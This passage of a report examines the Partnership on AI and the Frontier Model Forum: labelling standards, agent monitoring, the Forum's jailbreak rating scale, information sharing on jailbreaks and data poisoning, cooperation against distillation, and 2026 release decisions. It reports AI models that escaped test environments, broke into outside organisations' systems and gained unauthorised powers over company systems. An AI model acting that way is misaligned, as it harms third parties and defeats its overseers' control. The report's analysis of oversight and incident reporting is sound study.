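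The Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, which announced the final round of cases, reports that all 18 supporters had contributed one and that the collection was ending in its current form. The Partnership then published recommendations on seven themes in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), but cautioned that it had drawn these recommendations from a limited sample.

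### The C2PA standard

The Partnership's framework deals with what companies should disclose. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a technical standard for recording where a file came from. When an AI program creates a picture, it can attach a digitally signed record that identifies the picture as AI-generated and includes a cryptographic hash of it. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches the hash.

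If someone edits the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, and a screenshot of it has no record. A valid record can therefore be good evidence of where a picture came from, but a missing record is not evidence that a picture is genuine.

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and Truepic, an image-authentication company, helped found the coalition in 2021 and later supported the Partnership's framework. They had committed to recording the origins of media two years before the framework appeared, so it can't have started that work. The framework might have had more influence on companies that took up the subject later, or on matters the standard doesn't cover, such as consent.

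Disclosure also has technical gaps. In its 2024 checklist for open models, the Partnership on AI wrote that there was no robust way to mark text generated by either open or closed models. It considered watermarks and cryptographic records promising for images, audio and video, although each method has drawbacks. A company that runs its own model can watermark everything the model produces, but someone running an open model can skip that step. Labels are therefore more dependable for content from companies that have agreed to use them than for content from people trying to deceive.

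### Why labels were easier to agree on

A company can label its images without delaying its launch. It might lose some users who don't want their pictures marked, but it doesn't give a rival months alone in the market. In terms of the two-developer example, the difference between restraint and going ahead is small.

A shared format also changes the companies' incentives. Suppose that adding labels costs a company 1 and brings it a benefit of 3 if its rival uses the same format, because websites then have reason to build software that reads it. If both adopt the format, each gains 2. A company that adopts it alone loses 1, and one that doesn't adopt it gets nothing. These numbers are illustrative, but unlike in the earlier table, neither company gains by dropping the format once both have adopted it.

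Let p again be the probability a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. Adopting the format is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive if p is above one third. A forum that only builds trust can therefore change a company's decision here, whereas in the earlier example no amount of trust was enough in a single round.

Some companies also benefit from proving that media is real. Truepic worked with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine and support prosecutors with the results. Customers who want such a record will choose a product that provides it, but fewer customers want a developer to delay its next model.

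Compliance with the synthetic media guidance is also easier to check than compliance with the model deployment guidance. A journalist can make an image with a company's tool, post it on a platform and look for a label, but can't see whether a developer gave its evaluators enough time or overruled them. Journalists can test labeling without the Partnership's permission, which partly makes up for its decision not to audit supporters.

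Governments were also starting to regulate AI-generated content during these years, as the Partnership noted when it announced the final cases. Companies may have adopted labels partly to prepare for those laws or to discourage stricter ones. The Partnership may have made agreement easier, but customers, governments and a technical coalition were also pushing for labels.

### Monitoring AI agents

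The Partnership's recent safety work concerns AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking a trip. The Partnership's *Agents of Change* describes this work as building on the organization's two frameworks. The first major report from this work, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, appeared on 11 September 2025. Its authors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, as well as universities and policy groups. Two publications on agent governance followed that month.

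Real-time failure detection is software that monitors an agent as it works and stops it or alerts a person when something looks wrong. According to the report, the need for it depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that drafts a CV with a fixed set of tools needs little supervision. One that chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and transfers money needs much more, because a payment may be impossible to recover and a small early mistake can affect every later step. Since no single check catches everything, the report recommended checks before an action, during it, and across the whole sequence of steps.

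Monitoring lacks some advantages that labels had. The report warns that it can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor can overwhelm people with false alarms or miss critical failures. The report also raises the question of whether markets and policy would give companies enough reason to pay for monitoring. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer's monitoring works until it fails.

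Srikumar and a co-author argued in an opinion piece, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, that limits on what an agent may do protect only against failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the failures no one predicted. In February 2026 the Partnership held a panel on the subject in New Delhi, which also drew on the Frontier Model Forum's work on safety thresholds, according to the Partnership's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

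All this work concerns how to supervise systems that companies have already decided to deploy, and much of it is written for the businesses that use them. But in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks used to build agents do not consistently produce the basic records a business would need to monitor those agents.

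## 2023–2026: What the Frontier Model Forum does

On 26 July 2023, while the Partnership was drafting its guidance on model deployment, four companies in its working group, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a separate body called the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint statement, posted as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they gave it three tasks for its first year: to identify best practices, coordinate safety research, and create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. They named the Partnership among the efforts they hoped to support, so they did not present the Forum as a replacement for it.

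Chris Meserole became executive director of the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum said both had shown that they were working on frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. In June 2026 it still had the same six members.

### Membership, money and control

In 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The Forum's later definition, in *Our mission*, is easier to apply. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company whose best model is eight months behind the leaders would probably qualify. The Forum chose the looser definition to bring in more organisations that could contribute.

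Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must also show a record on safety by publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing its guidelines for dealing with those risks, and supporting outside evaluations. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum's membership criteria are harder to meet than the Partnership's, which require members to endorse eight tenets and get the board's approval. One of the Forum's criteria requires evidence that the applicant's safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". But a company can meet that condition without ever delaying a deployment, and the criteria do not mention later inspections or expulsion.

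The two bodies differ in most other respects too:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Business league, section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code | Charity |
| Members | Six AI developers | About 140 companies, non-profits and other organisations |
| Board | Employees of the member companies | Equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits |
| Source of money | Members' fees | Companies 53 per cent, philanthropy 47 per cent (2025) |
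| Revenue | $2 million (2024), $3 million (2025) | $9.0 million (2024) |
| Main subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | Many effects of AI on people, including work and media |

The Frontier Model Forum's figures come from its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) and are for financial years. The report lists the Forum's six directors, one from each member. Most have titles in policy or public affairs, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. They can take the Forum's advice back to their companies, but most of them probably do not decide when a model launches.

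In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to guide the Forum's strategy, but the annual report does not mention one. Outsiders attend some of the Forum's expert meetings, including a working group on biology that meets every two months, but they have no vote on what the Forum does. Access Now, by contrast, had been a member of the Partnership, though it complained of weaknesses in the Partnership's arrangements when it resigned.

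Business leagues may lobby under US law, but the Forum has a policy against it. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, the Forum's director promised not to advocate specific policy measures. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and urged policymakers to build on existing information channels instead of creating new ones. By then the Forum had also sent five written comments to the US government. None of this necessarily counts as lobbying, but granting the requests would help the Forum and its members. The Partnership was in a similar position in 2018, when it commented on California's bail law.

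### The AI Safety Fund

The four founding companies and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The donors were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The fund began with more than $10 million, and the Forum's annual report puts it at $12 million.

The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, giving $4 million to 12 recipients it had approached. They worked on tests for biological risk and other dangerous capabilities, and on ways to identify deceptive behaviour. The fund invited proposals for the second round and received more than 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients, who shared about $5.2 million. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that could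 detect an AI agent's scheming without seeing the model's inner workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The two rounds total $9.2 million, about three-quarters of the fund.

The best-documented result is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, cover problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. A model that answers them well could give someone whose experiment has failed practical help beyond textbook knowledge. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and planned to release them only after a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

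The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, also paid for a laboratory experiment. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes the design, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with several steps, one group using a leading AI model and the other only the internet. If the group with the model succeeds more often, the model has given real help, which a written test cannot establish. Before any release, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results to determine whether and when to publish them.

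A single company might not pay for this useful work, since its rivals would benefit equally. The work also produces evidence that could count against the members, because a high score on the virology test reflects badly on the model's developer. A company can run such a test before releasing a model. But under the rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund could support research only on models that developers had already deployed, so grantees could not use the money to examine a model while its developer was still deciding whether to release it.

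The fund has also become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Employees of the companies whose models the grantees study now oversee the organisation that manages the grants. There is no sign that this has affected any result, and the Forum had little choice once Meridian closed, but a critic could reasonably ask who picks the next projects. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

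### What the briefs standardise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. The first brief appeared on 24 October 2023, the same day as the Partnership's deployment guidance. It dealt with the meaning of "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Agreeing on terms has some value, because two companies can both claim to have red-teamed a model when one spent a day on it and the other a month.

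Later publications moved from terms to methods:

| Publication | Date | What it tries to make common |
|---|---|---|
| *Foundational Security Practices* | July 2024 | Basic measures for protecting frontier models |
| *Components of Safety Frameworks* | November 2024 | The parts of a company's safety framework |
| *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | December 2024 | Names for biological tests, sorted by method and subject |
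| *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | March 2025 | Which results to publish, share with trusted experts, or keep private |
| *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | May 2025 | When a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or safeguards |
| *Third-Party Assessments* | August 2025 | How outside assessors fit into a safety framework |

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards each would require. The Forum claims in its annual report to have "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks, but the dates suggest a smaller role. On 21 May 2024, AI companies signed safety commitments in connection with a summit in Seoul (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). The 16 signatories included all six Forum members. They agreed to publish safety frameworks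 if they had not already done so (Benjamin, *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*). The Forum published its brief on the components of a framework almost six months later, and its technical reports on how to apply one began in April 2025.

The Forum therefore helped companies fill in a policy they had already promised to write. Several of its briefs describe existing practice. The Forum presented its security brief as a baseline understanding of how companies currently protect their models, and its biosafety brief as an account of "emerging industry consensus". Such briefs can still change what companies do, because a developer writing its first framework is likely to copy the structure its rivals have agreed on. That effect would be hard to show, though, because experts from the same companies help write the briefs and then carry them out.

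The biosafety threshold is the most important of these for release decisions. If every member looks for the same warning sign, outsiders can compare how they respond to it. But reaching the threshold means only that a model "may require" more assessment or stronger safeguards. Two companies could agree that their models had reached it, and one could still launch the next day while the other waited three months.

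In the second half of 2026 the Forum published something that looks less like a record of existing practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. An assessor gives each jailbreak a score in four categories:

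- how much capability the attacker gains
- how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The total determines the jailbreak's tier. A trick that works on one obscure question would rank low, while one that lets anyone get working attack software from a model by pasting in a paragraph would rank high. Companies can then fix the worst jailbreaks first.

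A scale of this kind would have been useful in June 2026, after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Fable and the model went offline. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, it was still unclear a week later whether the jailbreak was severe or even whether it was a jailbreak. Both companies belonged to the Forum, which had not yet published a common way to assess such findings. Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on benchmarks for future cases. The Forum's scale addresses similar issues, although its announcement did not mention the episode.

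In that announcement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the scale, and Meta did not comment. No company committed there to withdrawing or delaying a model whose jailbreaks reach the top tier. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### The information-sharing agreement

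In March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch, all six members signed an agreement to share information about risks. Before then, they had practised by sharing material that was already public or about to be. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them.

Participation is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories.

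Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Suppose OpenAI finds a prompt that gets past its own safeguards and would probably work on Google's model too. Publishing the prompt would let criminals use it, but staying silent would leave Google exposed. Through the Forum, OpenAI can warn Google and the other members privately.

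Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share an attacker's methods, or technical signs that the same group is active elsewhere.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in dangerous ways. This category is the most directly relevant to decisions about frontier models, because a company that learned of a dangerous ability in a rival's new model could check its own model for it before launch.

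None of the three covers a planned launch date, how long a company spent testing, or whether it followed its own safety framework. The agreement helps members detect attackers and flaws, but not the breaches by rivals that mattered in the two-developer example.

Only the Frontier Model Forum's six members see the information they share with each other, and the Forum limits how they can use it. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. A company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model, strengthen its defences, or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a better product. Without that limit, a company would be helping its competitors each time it reported a problem, and would soon stop reporting. The Forum also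 designed the system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

The Frontier Model Forum gave the first public account of the results in its *Progress Update* of February 2026. It reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information that the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum gave no example of a member warning rivals about a dangerous ability in its own model. Such a warning would be much more commercially sensitive, since it would reveal what an unreleased model can do.

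In May the Frontier Model Forum went further and wrote that the sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is more interesting than a count of meetings because it concerns what the firms did, but the Forum did not name a company, describe a fix, or give any figures. Like the Partnership's 2020 claim about its fairness work, the claim fails the third test of influence because the body is crediting itself.

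Secrecy is easier to defend in the Forum's case, because the details of a working jailbreak could help an attacker. The Forum could still publish how many vulnerabilities its members reported in a year, how many affected more than one company, and how long they took to fix, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

The founders had intended governments and other outsiders to take part in the sharing. By May 2026 the Forum described the arrangement among members as a pilot. It planned to add other frontier AI companies and was exploring what it could share with governments. In slides prepared for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 May, the Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

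The Forum distinguishes between voluntary sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, and incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It advised governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger incident reporting, because a company would tell its rivals less about a near miss if it then had to report it to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, but under this approach six companies could know about a serious weakness while the authorities did not. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspection programme, the Forum's sharing agreement is not backed by a regulator.

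### Cooperation against copying

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about companies that copied their models. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three wanted to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from American models in breach of the terms of service. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the information-sharing as something the companies had announced, which makes the report sound firmer than it was.

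The copying method is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. The student acquires many of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost than developing them from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that companies also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Meserole used "adversarial distillation" for industrial-scale copying that breaks a provider's terms.

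A company that wants to copy a model this way can spread its questions over many accounts and several providers, so that no single provider sees enough to be sure of the copying. If Google blocks a suspicious group of accounts, the company behind them can switch to OpenAI. Providers could spot both tactics more easily if they shared warning signs. Such sharing would fit most naturally under threats in the Forum's agreement.

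The Forum argues that copying is a safety problem because the student model learns what the teacher can do but doesn't necessarily inherit its safeguards. Filters and account checks stay on the original provider's servers. If the student's developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without being monitored. Meserole told Congress that any effort to protect critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation.

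This risk is real, but the commercial interest is just as plain. That April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor. A student model's danger depends on its abilities and safeguards, so it could be dangerous even if it competes with no one. An article in Just Security combined the two concerns, arguing that copying undermines the economic basis of America's lead in AI and could pass advanced abilities to the Chinese military.

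One way to separate the companies' safety and commercial motives is to ask how they would respond to an equally capable open model that had not been copied from anyone, since it would create much the same danger of misuse. Meta, a Forum member, published the weights of its Llama models for years, and there is no public evidence that the other members made a comparable effort to stop it. A defender could reply that Meta tested its models and belonged to a body that expected it to, while a secretive copier may do no testing. This reply has some merit, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheap imitations.

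FDD welcomed the cooperation as a strong first step. Chinese state media, as quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), took it as evidence of American anxiety about China's progress. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the Forum had been founded to advance safety research and had since become a channel for detecting distillation. That exaggerates the change, since between May and July 2026 the Forum also published briefs on information sharing, the security of AI agents, tests in several languages, and biological tools.

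The episode suggests which subjects rivals find it easy to cooperate on. The Forum published its brief on distillation on 23 February, and the press reported joint action six weeks later, whereas the general agreement had taken 20 months. The comparison is a little unfair because the legal arrangements already existed by 2026. But distillation was also an easy subject for cooperation because the opponent was outside the group, each company could protect its revenue by helping the others, and none had to admit a weakness in its own safety work or postpone a launch. Jailbreaks share some of these advantages, since a scandal at one company can harm the reputation of all, but an agreement to delay releasing a powerful model has none of them.

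### The case for and against a members-only body

The best argument for the Forum is that companies cannot do some safety work in front of critics. A company's lawyers may approve sending an unrepaired jailbreak to five other developers that have signed the same agreement and face the same problem, but they are unlikely to approve sending it to an organisation with 140 partners, some of which campaign against the company. The bacterial prompts and the details of attackers' methods also have to stay private for a time. A broader body could publish advice on these subjects, as the Partnership did, but would have trouble handling the material itself.

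Shared terms and methods are also useful outside the companies. A government that wants to require tests for biological risk has to specify which tests, and it can start from a taxonomy. The Forum has commented on NIST's draft guidance and standards, and its members have experience running such tests that is hard to find elsewhere.

However, the companies control the agenda. The board has no outside directors, so nobody on it is likely to propose a subject that all six companies would rather avoid. The Forum has published advice on testing models, securing them and reporting the results, but none of the titles of its 23 briefs and reports mentions how long to delay a launch or what to do when a rival refuses to wait. Antitrust law may partly explain this gap, but an outside director could have asked for a paper on those questions.

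The Forum's guidance also creates no binding duties. A member that ignores a brief faces no penalty under the published rules, and the sharing agreement lets each company decide what to disclose. Expulsion would be a weak threat. An expelled company would lose its rivals' warnings, but the remaining members would lose that company's warnings too, so they would have some reason to keep even a careless member.

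The Forum could meet part of the criticism, without opening the channel to everyone, by letting a panel of independent experts inspect the sharing records under a duty of confidentiality. The panel would report whether the claimed improvements happened, so the public would not have to rely on the Forum's word. The Forum already accepts similar review of the laboratory experiment on novices, where independent experts see sensitive results before the public does.

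In his testimony, Meserole gave the Forum's own view of its record, citing the sharing agreement, more than $10 million for research, and new practices for managing risk. He also argued that the cyber abilities of the latest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, for instance, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within roughly a year. The leading models reached around 80 per cent, and Anthropic then reported 93 per cent for its Mythos model.

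He said he had joined the Forum because the world would need trusted channels to carry information about AI's capabilities from companies to the public and policymakers. But he told the subcommittee that policymakers' awareness of where cyber capabilities were heading had been "relatively low". Some member companies had their own voluntary arrangements with the US government, and the Forum had published its briefs. However, only the six companies could still use the Forum's private channel to discuss the capabilities that worried them most.

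## 2022–2026: Who decided when frontier models were trained and released

Neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum ever had a vote on when a company trained or released a model, but either could have influenced a company through its guidance, a private warning, or pressure from other members. The table lists nine decisions in which such influence would have mattered.

| Made public | Decision | Who decided | Reason given | Known part of the Partnership or the Forum |
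|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch ChatGPT | OpenAI | To learn from users | None (the Forum did not exist) |
| March 2023 | Release GPT-4 after months of testing | OpenAI | To make the model safer first | None (the Forum did not exist) |
| February 2026 | Drop a pledge to pause | Anthropic | To avoid slowing down while rivals went ahead | None |
| April 2026 | Limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | None |
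| August 2026 | Pause some training for two weeks, and a larger run for longer | OpenAI | The July incident and early results from Astra | None |
| August 2026 | Pause some training for several weeks | Anthropic | To improve monitoring and containment | None |
| September 2026 | Restrict the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | A threshold in its own safety framework | Possibly a shared scale for rating jailbreaks |
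| September 2026 | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its researchers' safety concerns | None |
| November 2026 | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | To protect model weights and improve alignment | None |

Seven of the nine involve waiting or holding something back. That should favour the two bodies, whose advice was more likely to encourage caution than a launch. The list covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published accounts of their delays, so little can be inferred from it about Google, Meta or developers in China.

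### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and said it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, said in a 2024 interview that the directors had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. If OpenAI's managers did not consult the board that could dismiss them, they probably did not wait for advice from an outside forum. The Partnership on AI had only begun to consider product launches that year, so it had little advice to offer.

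OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after more than six months of work on safety. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help.

OpenAI described this work in the GPT-4 system card, a report on the model's risks. It also described asking expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the release more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released the model in March anyway. It had no assurance that rivals would also hold back for those six months, a problem Askell and colleagues had described in 2019 while at OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum was founded four months after the release.

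### Where safety frameworks came from

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum. They had probably been planning it for some time, but the order of events suggests that the government's request helped create it.

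None of these commitments specified a test result that should stop a release. Safety frameworks came closer. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised in it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It credited ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, with important ideas. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the summit in Seoul.

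At that summit, 16 companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. This is the closest that rival developers have come to a written norm about developing and deploying frontier models. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, but the idea came from a non-profit and one company's policy. The Forum later gave advice on how to write a framework.

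California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of the practice law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another for its real decisions.

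### How well companies kept their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

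A company with excellent security would also score zero if it never described that security, so these figures measure openness as much as conduct. But the commitments were supposed to reassure the public, and a promise that nobody outside the company can check does little to reassure people.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored 52 per cent. The gap between those scores and 52 per cent is a rough estimate of what the Forum could achieve by spreading good practice among its members, which is the aim of many of its briefs. Sharing existing practices would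 not have fixed the most important omission, because companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

Anthropic once came closer than most to making such a promise, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the two-developer example, a company in this situation gets 2 if it delays alone and 4 if it releases alongside its rival.

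Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic can miss these goals and keep training, whereas its old pledge specified what it had to do if it fell short. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain, but that commitment carried no penalty. Anthropic also remained a member of the Forum, whose criteria require only that a company's safety reviews can lead to a delay.

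Both studies appeared before the incidents of 2026, which showed how much a check on public documents can miss. Anthropic last updated its account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments on 23 July 2026, the same day it began a review that found its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It shared the model only with a limited group of organisations that work on critical infrastructure and widely used software, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give them time to secure that software before other models with similar abilities became common.

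The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to SOFX's *Unauthorized Group Gained Access to Anthropic’s Exclusive AI Model* (2026). Of these, only Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum. Anthropic ran the programme itself and seems to have chosen companies for the software and equipment they maintain.

The restriction probably put Anthropic at some disadvantage. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, pointed out that he made this claim only months afterwards. Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to present its past decisions favorably. Still, it could have sold the model more widely in April.

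The limits on access were also imperfect. By 23 April Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached the model through one of its outside vendors. Anthropic could still cut off intruders because it had not given out the weights, whereas Stability AI could not do so after Stable Diffusion leaked.

### How word of the July incidents spread

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).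 Both accounts could be true if the security team discovered the activity after the FBI was alerted.

Anthropic then found similar cases of its own. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the sequence. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, suspended all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. News of these and later cases travelled through several channels:

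| 2026 | Who passed on the information | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | Public disclosure |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Public post |
| 27 July | Anthropic | Direct notice to the affected organisations and its testing partner |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Public post |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Report on an incident in its own tests of a Claude model |
| 5 August | OpenAI researchers | Talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
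| 28 September | Transluce, an AI research laboratory | Report to the Canadian government about suspected AI agents |

No one has publicly described using the Forum's private channel in any of these cases. All six members had signed its agreement more than a year earlier, and its "capabilities of concern" included cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous action. The channel would have been a natural place for OpenAI to send an early warning.

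On 4 July, before the break-in, an internal outage at OpenAI revealed that its agents had obtained unauthorized powers over company systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident 17 days later. A warning about the agents' powers in the meantime could have led other developers to search their own records sooner.

Anthropic's timing suggests that it received no such warning, or did not act on one. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company's review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a public post that developers outside the Forum could also read, cited OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged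 other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

The public post therefore worked as a warning system, at least between these two companies. It reached everyone at once, but only after OpenAI had worked out enough of what had happened to publish it. Private sharing should let a company warn others earlier, when it only suspects a problem.

OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached one of the agency's websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January that its first search had missed. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many were minor or unsuccessful, and some came from tests designed to provoke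 bad behaviour, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community "does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment" (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). OpenAI was developing its own framework. The Forum had published a brief on incident reporting in May, but OpenAI, one of its founding members, evidently did not consider it such a standard.

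### The training pauses of August

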